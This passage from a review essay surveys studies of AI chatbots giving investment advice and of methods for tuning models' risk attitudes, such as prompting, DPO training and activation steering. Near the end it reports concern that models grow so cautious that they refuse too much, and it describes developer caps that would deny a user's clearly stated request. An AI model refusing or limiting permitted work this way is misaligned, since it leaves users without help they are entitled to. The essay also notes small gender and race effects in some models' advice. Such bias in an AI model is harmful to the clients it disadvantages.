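An adviser can work out much of a client's capacity from facts but has to ask about willingness, so the rules also cover how advisers ask. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) write in *Same Person, Different Advice* that suitability rules require advisers to collect reliable information and check that it is consistent. They add that official guidance on robo-advisers, automated services that turn a short online questionnaire into a portfolio, stresses the design of the questionnaire.

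More than one portfolio can be suitable for the same client. Ross and Lo accept that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact percentages, partly because they disagree about future returns. Most audits therefore change either the model or one fact about the client, and record how the recommendation changes.

### One client, several models

Cho and colleagues had models fill in a questionnaire as if they were investors themselves. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested the advice models give to others. In May 2026, it gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented clients, five times each, and had them choose one of three portfolios for each client, with 30, 60 or 90 per cent in shares and the rest in bonds.

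Each model gave between 83 and 92 per cent of clients the same portfolio all five times, and no model ever moved a client from the most cautious portfolio to the riskiest. The table shows how often different models gave a client the same portfolio.

| Models compared | Clients given the same portfolio |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 94.2% |
| Gemini and Claude | 77.2% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 74.4% |
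| All three | 72.9% |

ChatGPT and Gemini recommended the cautious portfolio to roughly half of the clients. Claude recommended it to 28 per cent and the middle portfolio to half. Claude recommended more shares than ChatGPT for 253 clients and fewer for three. A client who asked Gemini for a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice would nearly always have received the same recommendation, while Claude's would have differed about a quarter of the time.

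Some of this agreement comes from the design. With only three portfolios on offer, a model that would otherwise recommend 50 per cent in shares and one that would recommend 70 would both pick 60. Every profile also stated the client's risk tolerance, investment horizon, goal and income, so two competent advisers should often agree. Real savers leave much of this out, which is why *AI Financial Advice* (2026) starts from prompts that ordinary people wrote.

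The models also responded differently to some of the same facts. With the other details held constant, ChatGPT and Gemini tended to recommend much more cautious portfolios for education savings than for retirement savings, while Claude tended to recommend bolder ones. The odds of a bolder portfolio were nearly three times as high for education as for retirement with Claude, and at most about a fifth as high with the other two.

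Even ChatGPT and Gemini could give different advice to a borderline client. One such client was a single 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, an income of $300,000 and 30 years until retirement. The estimated chance that the model would tell him to put 90 per cent in shares was 4 per cent for ChatGPT, 17 per cent for Claude and 37 per cent for Gemini. He is not typical, because the researchers picked a client near the boundary between two portfolios to make such differences visible.

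*One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using the local language in each. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the advice was nearly the same across countries and varied more between models. This is compatible with the high agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini, because even modest differences between models can exceed differences between countries that are close to zero.

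### Which shares the models pick

Two models can both recommend that a client hold 60 per cent in shares and still choose different companies. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. They compared the recommended holdings with a fund that tracks the world's stock markets and found that the models' choices shared several patterns.

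More than 93 per cent of the money in shares went to American companies, compared with 59 per cent in the world fund. Over half of the recommended investments were individual shares or actively managed funds, which tend to cost more and vary more than index funds. In some cases nearly 28 per cent went into the three most-traded shares of the previous three months, compared with 9 per cent in the benchmark.

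A saver could correct part of this by asking, though one who knows enough to ask for diversification has less need of the advice. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification, the American share fell to about 80 per cent, and ChatGPT's tendency to chase popular stocks fell to roughly the benchmark's level. Asking it only to avoid management fees had less effect.

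These models are now very old. A smaller check on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also out of date, found the same kinds of tilt and an even heavier concentration in a few industries. The choice of benchmark also biases the results somewhat towards Winder and colleagues' conclusion. Their prompts were in English and in dollars, so the models may have assumed an American client, and American savers have long favoured companies from their own country.

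Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models could generally give suitable advice, and that the portfolios' past performance was similar to that of professionally managed ones. Larger models adapted their advice to the investor more than smaller ones did. Fieberg and colleagues too saw signs of a bias towards home markets.

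The two verdicts differ mainly because Fieberg and colleagues checked whether a portfolio's overall level of risk suited the investor, while Winder and colleagues checked whether it spread that risk widely. Anna could receive exactly as much risk as she asked for, with nearly all of it in American technology companies. If thousands of other savers who wanted high risk received the same shares, they would all lose money at once when that industry fell, even though each had received a suitable level of risk.

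### Models beside professional advisers

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) reports a comparison of nine AI models with 190 human professionals. Each read the same descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and, for each client, recommended one of seven portfolios ranked by risk.

Most of the models were more cautious than the professionals and responded less to differences between the clients. However, some newer models recommended more risk than the professionals did, and one version of GPT-5.2 came close to matching the overall spread of human recommendations. A model could match that spread and still recommend the riskier portfolios to the wrong clients, so the School advises testing models client by client.

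The most cautious model's recommendation would have turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. That is growth of about 3.2 per cent a year rather than 4.3 per cent, a difference of about one percentage point, which is what a human adviser typically charges. After a 1 per cent annual fee, the average human recommendation would have produced £190,300.

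The School says that the models' caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, meaning how much a portfolio's value swings. This result depends on the returns the researchers assumed for each portfolio. Someone like Ben may also care more about a bad year than about long-term volatility, especially if he would sell in a panic.

The human advisers are an awkward baseline for other reasons too. An earlier draft of the study, *Financial advice behavior* by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), shows that they answered in late 2019 and early 2020, several years before the models did and in a very different economy. It also shows that they projected their own tastes onto clients. Advisers who held more shares had real clients who held more shares. Advisers with riskier portfolios were also more likely to recommend the riskiest options to the fictional clients, so clients choosing like-minded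 advisers can't be the whole explanation.

Other research on human advisers supports the same conclusion. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked professionals and ordinary people how much invented investors should put into risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory in adjusting their advice to the investor's circumstances, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced it. The professionals gave more weight than the lay advisers to the investor's circumstances, and also to their own income and risk aversion. People complained that financial advice was too uniform well before chatbots gave any. Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier work by Foerster and colleagues, who found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

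In a newer comparison, which Bakshi and colleagues also cite, Rumpf and colleagues found that a language model's advice responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advice did. The King's study found that models respond less than professionals to differences between clients, but its advisers had to judge each client's attitude to risk from their age, wealth, career and way of life. The most likely explanation for the different results is that models respond strongly to an explicit statement about risk and weakly to everything from which a human might infer a client's attitude to it. If so, Ben would get cautious advice by saying that he wants it, but describing his life would help him less.

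### Which facts about a client count

Ross and Lo tested this idea by working out which facts about a client drive a model's advice. They generated 1,000 artificial clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts, families, horizons and risk tolerances, and asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict a chatbot's recommendations from the client's details, and gave the most weight to the details that helped most with the prediction.

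Ross and Lo measure how concentrated the weights are by squaring each detail's share of the total and adding up the squares. With only three details, the concentration would be 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 if risk tolerance carried 80 per cent of the weight and age and income 10 per cent each. It would be 0.33 if all three carried equal weight, and 1 if only one mattered.

The concentration was 0.78 for the amount that GPT-4o put into shares. Nearly all of that came from risk tolerance, which carried 88 per cent of the weight (0.88² ≈ 0.77). The simple model also predicted GPT-4o's recommendations well, explaining 88 per cent of their variation. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", because a decision that should depend on many facts depends mainly on one or two.

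Their second measure compares the portfolios of different clients. For each product, they take the smaller and the larger of two clients' percentages, then divide the sum of the smaller figures by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose Anna has 60 per cent in a share fund and 40 per cent in bonds, and Ben has 20 and 80. The smaller figures total 20 + 40 = 60 and the larger ones 60 + 80 = 140, so the similarity is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. Scores range from 0, for portfolios with no products in common, to 1, for identical portfolios.

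| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in the amount put into shares | Average similarity between clients | Similarity with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance had a weight of 57 to 88 per cent across most of the models, but the range in their detailed results for shares, shown here, starts slightly lower. A similarity of 0.36 means two clients had about 53 per cent of their money in the same products, and 0.43 means about 60 per cent.

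The two measures rank the models in almost opposite orders. GPT-4o relied most heavily on risk tolerance, yet its portfolios differed most from client to client. This is possible because the second measure counts every difference between portfolios, whatever the reason. A model would score as more personalised if it gave one client a fund of America's 500 largest companies and the next a fund of the whole American market, although the two funds behave almost identically. It would score even higher if it picked products at random.

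The last column shows the results when Ross and Lo required the models to look up interest rates and market conditions first. All four models then spread each client's money more widely, but three of them also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because the searches led to the same currently popular products. When searching was optional, the models almost never did it.

Search also made the full-size GPT-5.4's explanations somewhat more personal, while its portfolios became more alike. Models from two other companies compared its explanations with and without search. They judged the version with search more relevant to the client in 37 per cent of cases, less relevant in about 3 per cent, and equally relevant in the rest. A client who judged the advice by its explanation would have wrongly concluded that search had made the portfolio more personal too.

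### Whether risk tolerance should dominate

It is less clear that relying on risk tolerance is a mistake. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues saw the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. In the simplest textbook version of that theory, the best fraction of savings to hold in shares is

expected extra return on shares ÷ (risk aversion × variance of that return).

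If shares are expected to return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a standard deviation of 16 points, the variance is 0.16² = 0.0256. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 should hold 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.0256), or 78 per cent, in shares. Someone with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 31 per cent. Age, income and wealth do not appear in the formula, so under these assumptions a perfect adviser would give all the weight to risk tolerance.

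The formula leaves out things that real clients have, such as future wages, debts and a house deposit due next spring. These mostly affect a client's capacity for risk, and Ross and Lo are right that suitability requires an adviser to consider them. But their percentages don't measure how far the models fall short, because no one knows the right percentages. The weights also depend on the mix of clients. If every client had called themselves moderate, risk tolerance would have carried no weight. Because the researchers varied each trait independently, some clients may have been 75 years old with a horizon of more than 30 years.

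The models did use other facts about a client when those facts were plainly relevant to a product. For all four models, whether the client was saving for education best predicted how much the model put into tax-advantaged accounts, which included a college savings plan. For GPT-5.4, the amount of money the client had readily available best predicted how much the model put into cash.

Other audits find larger effects of time horizon and age. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, the time horizon had a very large effect on all three models' advice, as did risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues described real American households to seven newer models, changing only the client's willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. At 10, the models recommended an average of 85 per cent in shares for clients under 40 but 55 per cent for those aged 60 and over. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini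 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for anyone.

Age therefore limits how much risk the models recommend to clients willing to take it, but does not lead them to recommend risk to clients who refuse it. This is roughly how capacity for risk and willingness to take it ought to combine. Wealth seems to matter less. In Bakshi and colleagues' test, the advice given to richer and poorer households changed with their answer about risk at about the same rate, and *One Advisor for the Whole World?* reports that models do not account for a household's assets and debts even when these are stated.

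A client's gender and race should not affect investment advice once the financial facts are known. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found that Claude recommended slightly riskier portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, and that Gemini recommended slightly safer ones to clients who were not white. For the borderline client described above, Gemini's chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio fell from 37 per cent to between 27 and 29 per cent if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. These effects are small, and the evidence that the models differ in this respect is weak. Fieberg and colleagues found no sign of discrimination by gender.

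### The same person two years later

People's stated willingness to take risk can change within two years, which matters if advice depends so heavily on it. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 which of four statements, ranging from substantial risk to none, came closest to the financial risk they were willing to take. Among households in which the same person answered both times, Bakshi and colleagues found that 41 per cent chose a different statement in 2009.

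They then took 800 of the households and, in October 2026, gave seven models two descriptions of each. Both descriptions gave the client's age, education, income and wealth in 2007. They differed only in the answer to the risk question, which came from 2007 in one description and from 2009 in the other. The table shows how much the recommended percentage in shares changed.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same description repeated |
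|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

When the advice for a household changed, it typically shifted by a quarter to a third of the household's savings. The last column shows that the models' randomness explains little of this shift. Asking a model to act in the client's best interest, or having the client describe themselves in the first person, made hardly any difference.

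The models also resemble each other in how much their advice changes with the answer to the four-step question, a similarity that comparing portfolios can miss. All the models, which come from five companies, moved their advice by 20 to 28 points per step. Among the surveyed households, people one step apart differed by only about 10 points in their actual holdings. Bakshi and colleagues treat the household figure as a rough reference, since many people rarely adjust their investments.

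Advice was least stable for young clients, moving by an average of 20 points for those under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models responded more strongly to those changes because they limit older clients' shares but don't limit younger clients' in the same way. Poorer households also received less stable advice, but most of that difference disappeared once Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for age.

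Some people's attitudes had surely changed between the two interviews, with a financial crisis in between, so their advice should have changed too. In a second set of interviews, 171 people in Basel and Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart, without a crisis in between. Their advice moved by 11 to 18 points, about as much as the Americans' did. Neither set of interviews can fully separate real changes in attitude from careless answers.

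### Discounting an unreliable answer

A statistician would handle an unreliable answer by giving it less weight. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard formula in which the weight depends on how closely people's two answers are correlated, and on how much of the answer the other facts about a client already predict. These figures were 0.47 and 0.21 for the American households, which gives

weight = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

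Suppose the four answers score from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and people of Ben's age, income and wealth score 2 on average. Ben answers 1. The best estimate of his attitude is 2 − 0.33 × (2 − 1), or 1.67, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more ordinary one next time. If a model recommends 25 points more in shares for each step up the scale, it should recommend about 17 points more in shares than Ben's answer alone would imply.

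By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The estimate assumes that all of the change between interviews was noise. It also assumes that the advice the models give when told that the answer is very reliable reflects their view of how attitude should affect a portfolio. If the true correlation were 0.8, higher than any that Bakshi and colleagues know of for a single question, six models would still overreact by 30 to 50 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be about right.

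Human advisers respond to a client's stated risk tolerance about a third as strongly as a model does. The apparent closeness to the correct weight is probably a coincidence. The formula replaces the discounted part of the client's answer with what the client's circumstances predict, whereas human advisers partly replace it with their own tastes.

The formula also minimises error only on average, across everyone who has a profile like Ben's and gives the same answer. Some of them chose the most cautious answer only because they were having a bad day, and the correction helps them. But Ben meant his answer, so the correction gives him shares he does not want.

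Bakshi and colleagues saw how this could happen when they tried the simplest remedy. They added a note to 200 of the household descriptions, warning that about four people in ten choose a different statement a couple of years later. The note cut the average movement in advice by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models, and by 1 point for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the average recommended holding in shares rose from 4 to 22 per cent for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for clients who had given the two boldest answers.

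This went beyond what the formula recommends. The models mostly pulled clients towards a generic middle portfolio, with some adjustment for age, rather than towards the portfolio each client's circumstances would predict. Anna and Ben would both have moved closer to the standard 60–40 portfolio that had failed them. The pull towards the middle steadied advice that had followed clients' stated preferences too closely, but it did so by representing unusual clients less well.

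Collecting more answers did not help much either, at least in the form Bakshi and colleagues tried. They added three questions from the Basel and Berlin interviews about how likely the person was to make particular investments. The advice moved less, but it also differed less between people, and the ratio of the two did not detectably change for six of the seven models. Because the added questions were about specific products, a questionnaire with several questions about the same attitude might do better.

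### Asking the client

A good human adviser would ask a client why their answer had changed. Bakshi and colleagues tested this situation with 200 of the households, using a plan and analysis fixed in advance. Each model saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one step away. The adviser asked about the difference, and the client replied in one version that they had picked the wrong statement and in the other that the change was deliberate.

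An ideal adviser would ignore the mistake and follow the deliberate change. The table shows the average across the seven models. The last column compares the response to a deliberate change with the response of a model that gave advice immediately.

| What the model did | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response kept to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
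| Advised at once, with a warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Advised after one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

A model that gives advice immediately cannot tell the two clients apart, because their descriptions are identical. The warning roughly halved the model's response to both. For every model, the question removed nearly all of the unwanted movement and kept all of the wanted movement. The average movement after a mistake never exceeded 2.9 points. Putting the question and reply into a single message worked almost as well as a conversation, so the models benefited from the information rather than the exchange itself.

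The test was a best case. The researchers wrote the question and supplied clear replies, while a real client might answer "I'm not sure, what do most people do?" The test also relied on a previous answer that exposed the inconsistency, which a chatbot would not have in its first conversation with Ben. The models did not have to decide to ask a question, and in the main audit they could not have asked one because the instructions allowed only a number as a reply.

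The question also covered only the client's willingness to take risk. In this test, a client who confirmed a new taste for risk got a portfolio to match, and the models adjusted the portfolio slightly more for a confirmed change than for an unexplained one. To protect Anna's house deposit, a chatbot would also have to ask when she needs the money.

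## Experiments on fitting a model to an individual's preferences

Asking a user what they want helps only if the model can act on the answer. Researchers have tried to change models' attitudes to risk by describing a person in the prompt, training the models further, and altering their internal activity as they generate text.

To serve Anna and Ben, a method has to change the recommendation itself, and by the right amount, so that a mildly cautious saver and a very cautious one get different advice. It also has to work for people with the most extreme preferences, whom a shared default serves worst.

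### Describing the person in the prompt

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question risk-tolerance test from financial planning. The prompts were neutral, cautious (for example, a retiree who cannot afford any losses) or bold (a trader who does not mind losing everything). Scores start at 13, and higher scores mean more willingness to take risk.

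| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Bold prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before post-training | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |

Every model's risk attitude shifted in the requested direction, and the two ordinary assistants, labelled "Instruct", shifted furthest. Here post-training widened the range of attitudes a model could adopt on request, though it may narrow a model's default answers. The Instruct models also chose more consistently between lotteries. The best-fitting formula for a fixed risk attitude predicted 94 per cent of Llama Instruct's choices, compared with 70 per cent for Llama before post-training and 60 per cent for the DeepSeek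 reasoning model. However, only one or two models represent each kind of training, and some needed a different prompt format.

Other training can narrow the range of attitudes a model will adopt when instructed. The small Mistral model that Ouyang and colleagues trained on ethical examples stayed cautious even when told to be bold. But the audit by Bakshi and colleagues showed that current commercial models respond strongly to a stated attitude.

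Getting the amount right is harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts give only rough control, and in Basu's medical cases no change to the prompt had a statistically significant effect. A prompt can also change a model's answers on things the person never mentioned. When Cho and colleagues described an investor as risk-averse, GPT-4o also answered as if the investor needed the money sooner, and its time-horizon score fell from 16.9 to 12.3. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same for a risk-seeking investor, and its score fell from 18 to 10. Such a shift would be wrong for Anna and Ben, who can both wait ten years, whatever they think about risk.

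A few models have shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, a list of ten choices between a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize in each lottery rises from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. A player who considers only the average payoff switches to the risky lottery in row 5, and a player more willing to take risks switches earlier.

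Most of the models switched later when told to be cautious and earlier when told to love risk. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, and DeepSeek-chat took more risk when told to be cautious. The models had to reply with only a row number, and a lower number meant taking more risk, so DeepSeek-chat may have misread the scale. If so, it might not make the same error when giving ordinary advice.

### Describing a life instead of an attitude

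A user might describe his life and expect the chatbot to infer his preferences. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested this using descriptions of 400 invented people, half of them women, written by a language model. They gave two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three tasks for each person.

When asked to classify the person's attitude to risk, Llama labelled 94.5 per cent of the women and 24.5 per cent of the men risk-averse. When asked to divide $10 between American shares and government bonds as that person would, it put an average of $5.11 in shares for women and $6.33 for men. When it had to choose between gambles and sure amounts, its choices did not differ significantly between men and women or between age groups. The description of the person affected Llama's answers less as the task depended more on evaluating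 actual gambles.

Liu and colleagues consider the classifications reasonable because research has found women more cautious on average. But a difference in averages doesn't mean that nearly every woman is cautious, and a model that assumed so would give a bold woman poor advice. The stereotype may also come partly from the descriptions, since a language model wrote them.

### Training on matched examples

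Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the match through training. They labelled each invented person using the classification task and paired the person with one statement that fitted the label, such as a remark about the thrill of gambling, and one that did not. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the models to favour the fitting statement.

They tested the result on new invented people by fitting a formula to the models' choices. It values a gain of x dollars at x^α, so an α below 1 means caution and an α above 1 means boldness. If one ignores the formula's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth

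100 × 0.5^(1/α) dollars.

The published values of α for Llama give these amounts:

| Invented person | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about both gains and losses | $56.66 | $56.43 |
| Bold about both | $56.34 | $56.48 |

After training, the cautious person would pay less for the gamble than the other person, as expected, but only five cents less. The cautious person, an accountant in the researchers' example, would still pay more than the gamble's average value of $50. Attitudes to losses changed more. The weight that Llama gave to losses relative to gains rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for the cautious person, but someone who dreads losses should have a weight above 1. Liu and colleagues describe the training as effective, and nearly all the changes were in the right direction, but they were far too small to help Ben.

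The training examples may explain this, because they taught the models what a cautious person might say rather than what one would choose. Wang and colleagues trained their models on choices and got a much better match. They invented decision-makers whose attitudes followed known formulas, used each formula to choose between thousands of pairs of lotteries, and trained the models to make the same choices. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched five of these decision-makers on new questions. To show how much the decision-makers differ, the first column gives the amount each would consider equal to an even chance of $100 or $900, which is worth $500 on average.

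| Value of the gamble to the target | Match after imitation training | Match after DPO | Best possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $186 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| $300 | 83% | 92% | 94% |
| $356 | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| $468 | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| $802 | 92% | 98% | 99.9% |

DPO worked for both very cautious and very bold targets. With four options instead of two, the model's choices still matched the target's 78 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The $300 and $356 targets imply the same choice on most questions, so these figures do not quite show that the model learned the right amount of caution. Testing the model trained for one target on the other's choices would show whether it had learned the difference between them.

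The best possible match is below 100 per cent because the targets, like people, sometimes chose inconsistently. As the sure amount rises, people gradually choose it more often, but Mikaelson and colleagues found that most leading models switch abruptly from always gambling to never gambling. They suggest that an agent acting for someone might need to copy the gradual pattern. Some of the inconsistency may be error, though, and Ben might prefer an adviser that did not copy it.

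No real person supplied the choices in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and Ben would not answer thousands of questions about lotteries. A developer would have to estimate his formula from a few answers, and people often change their answers. It would be easier to put examples of his choices in the prompt, but when Wang and colleagues tried this with up to 40 examples, the match did not improve. A chatbot that tried to learn Ben's attitude from past conversations would face a similar task, although larger models may be better at it.

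### When the model's view of danger changes too

Wang and colleagues trained models on lotteries, then gave some of them the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking questionnaire. The models' willingness to take financial risks changed most, while their answers about health, ethics, leisure and social life changed much less. This limited transfer may be an advantage, since a person's boldness about shares is a poor guide to how they feel about surgery.

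The boldest model also rated risky activities as less dangerous, so the training had changed its perception of risk as well as its attitude to risk. Sun and colleagues took care to separate the two. Anna wants an adviser that accepts a one-in-three chance of loss on her behalf without telling her the chance is one in ten.

Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can change a model's values without causing misalignment elsewhere, meaning harmful behaviour on unrelated requests.

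### Altering the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, then add some multiple of it while the model writes:

new activity = old activity + c × direction.

If the direction represents boldness, a positive c should make the model bolder and a negative c more cautious. The method, called activation steering, leaves the model's stored weights unchanged, so one copy could serve Anna with one value of c and Ben with another.

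A common way to find a direction is to compare opposite answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. The researcher records the model's activity for each answer, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this for 250 questions.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, instead started from the model's own choices. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100. The gamble it chose was paired with a new random one in the next round. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from the kinds of gamble it kept most often over 3,000 rounds. They then asked it how appealing each gamble was, recorded its internal activity as numbers, and used a regression to find the combination of those numbers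 that best predicted its preferences. They used this combination as the direction.

They tested the direction on four classic problems, including a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Adding the direction made Gemma choose the gamble more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. For comparison, they built another direction from the difference between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "caution". It had little effect on the choices, so the vocabulary of risk was evidently a poor guide to how the model decided.

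Steering also changed how Gemma described risks. The researchers had it rate 150 risky activities and complete sentences about them. When they steered it towards boldness, it called stealing a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. Steering worked best on risk ratings at an early layer and on choices at a late one, so steering at a late layer might change Gemma's choices with less effect on its view of the danger, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

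They did not try to match a particular person either, so it is unknown whether some value of c would reproduce Ben's attitude. Increasing c may not be enough to reach the extremes. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which studied 50 behaviours, found that a trait grew stronger as steering increased, then weakened as steering increased further. The best steering strength also depended on the behaviour.

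Steering a model this way requires access to its internal activity. Outside researchers can study this kind of steering in open models, but only the developer of a leading commercial chatbot could offer Ben such a setting on it.

### Asking several models

A saver who cannot get one model to depart from its default advice could consult several, but this helps only if their defaults differ enough. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, three leading models gave 73 per cent of the invented clients the same portfolio, so consulting all three would have shown most clients no alternative.

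A panel of models also cannot represent preferences more extreme than those of its most extreme member. When Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for a person, the most cautious model valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at 7.76 tokens. None of the nine would match someone who valued the same gamble at 5 tokens.

Combining the answers can make matters worse by hiding the disagreement that was the reason for having a panel. Suppose 70 per cent of a large pool of models would recommend surgery to a certain patient, while the rest would recommend monitoring. If the patient saw the separate answers of three models drawn at random, they would include both recommendations 63 per cent of the time. If the patient saw only the majority vote of 11 models drawn at random, it would be for surgery 92 per cent of the time.

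Chandak and colleagues point out that choosing which models to use, how many, and how much weight to give each vote is itself a decision about values. Running several models also adds cost and delay. Even if a panel of models alerts patients to a real choice, they still need a model that responds to what they want.

### Predicting wishes from personal data

When a patient loses the capacity to decide, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed tests of such predictions and found that they were right 68 per cent of the time.

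*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on a patient's own material, such as emails, social media posts and past medical decisions, to predict which treatment the patient would choose. Earlier proposals relied on facts like age and sex, and critics objected that they treated patients as typical members of a group. Personal writing is less open to this objection because it can contain the patient's own reasons.

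Other objections still apply. What people write may not show which treatment they would want, because they write for an audience, few of them discuss treatments such as ventilators, and their wishes can change once they are ill. The predictor would also need intimate data. A patient could consent to its use in advance, but someone able to consent could also write down what treatment they want. Even if the prediction is correct, the patient did not make the decision, so following it may satisfy their wishes without respecting their right to choose.

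A predictor with high accuracy could also fail people with unusual wishes. Suppose 90 per cent of patients would want a treatment. A predictor that always answered "treat" would be right 90 per cent of the time, well above the relatives' 68 per cent, but wrong about every patient who would refuse. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for people with unusual wishes. They can measure accuracy only on people who can still answer, whose wishes may differ from those of the seriously ill.

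Anna and Ben can speak for themselves, so a prediction would be most useful to them as a reason to ask a question, such as whether Ben's past remarks about losing money still reflect how he feels.

### Who should set the limits

A model that could match any attitude exactly would still need limits. Suppose Anna wants all of her $50,000 in shares but needs $40,000 next spring for a house deposit. If shares could fall by a third, putting 60 per cent in them would leave her with $40,000 in the worst case. Anything more would put the house at risk. This limit comes from Anna's goals, so she should be able to lift it by saying she would rather wait for the house than miss the chance of a gain. The adviser should make sure she knows what she is giving up.

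This reasoning works only when the person who states the preference bears the risk. For example, a pension manager's taste for gambling is not a reason for a model to gamble with teachers' retirement savings.

When nobody has stated a preference, someone else has to choose a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that anyone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know the person's attitude is different. That would protect Ben before he states a preference and leave Anna free to ask for more risk.

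But it is not always clear which option is cautious. In the King's Business School comparison, the most cautious model's advice would have left a client with less money before fees after 20 years than the average human recommendation. A man with early prostate cancer risks its spread if he chooses monitoring and lasting side effects if he chooses surgery, so a rule that favours caution doesn't settle which he should choose.

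Developers can also set limits, as they already do when their models refuse requests. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are moving towards two extremes, either being so cautious that they refuse too much or being rigidly risk-neutral. A developer's limit applies to every user. If a chatbot never recommended more than 80 per cent in shares, most savers would not notice, but Anna could not get the 90 per cent she wants, even if she asked for it clearly.

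Regulators are better placed to set such limits because the public can see and contest their rules. Under the duty of suitability, for example, Anna's liking for risk does not by itself justify a portfolio that could make her lose her house.

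## Evidence from real users and products

Default AI advice that suits few people does little harm if hardly anyone asks for it or acts on it. Surveys, experiments with bank customers and pension savers, and trading records now give some evidence of how people use AI advice, though mostly advice about money.

### Who asks, and which chatbots they use

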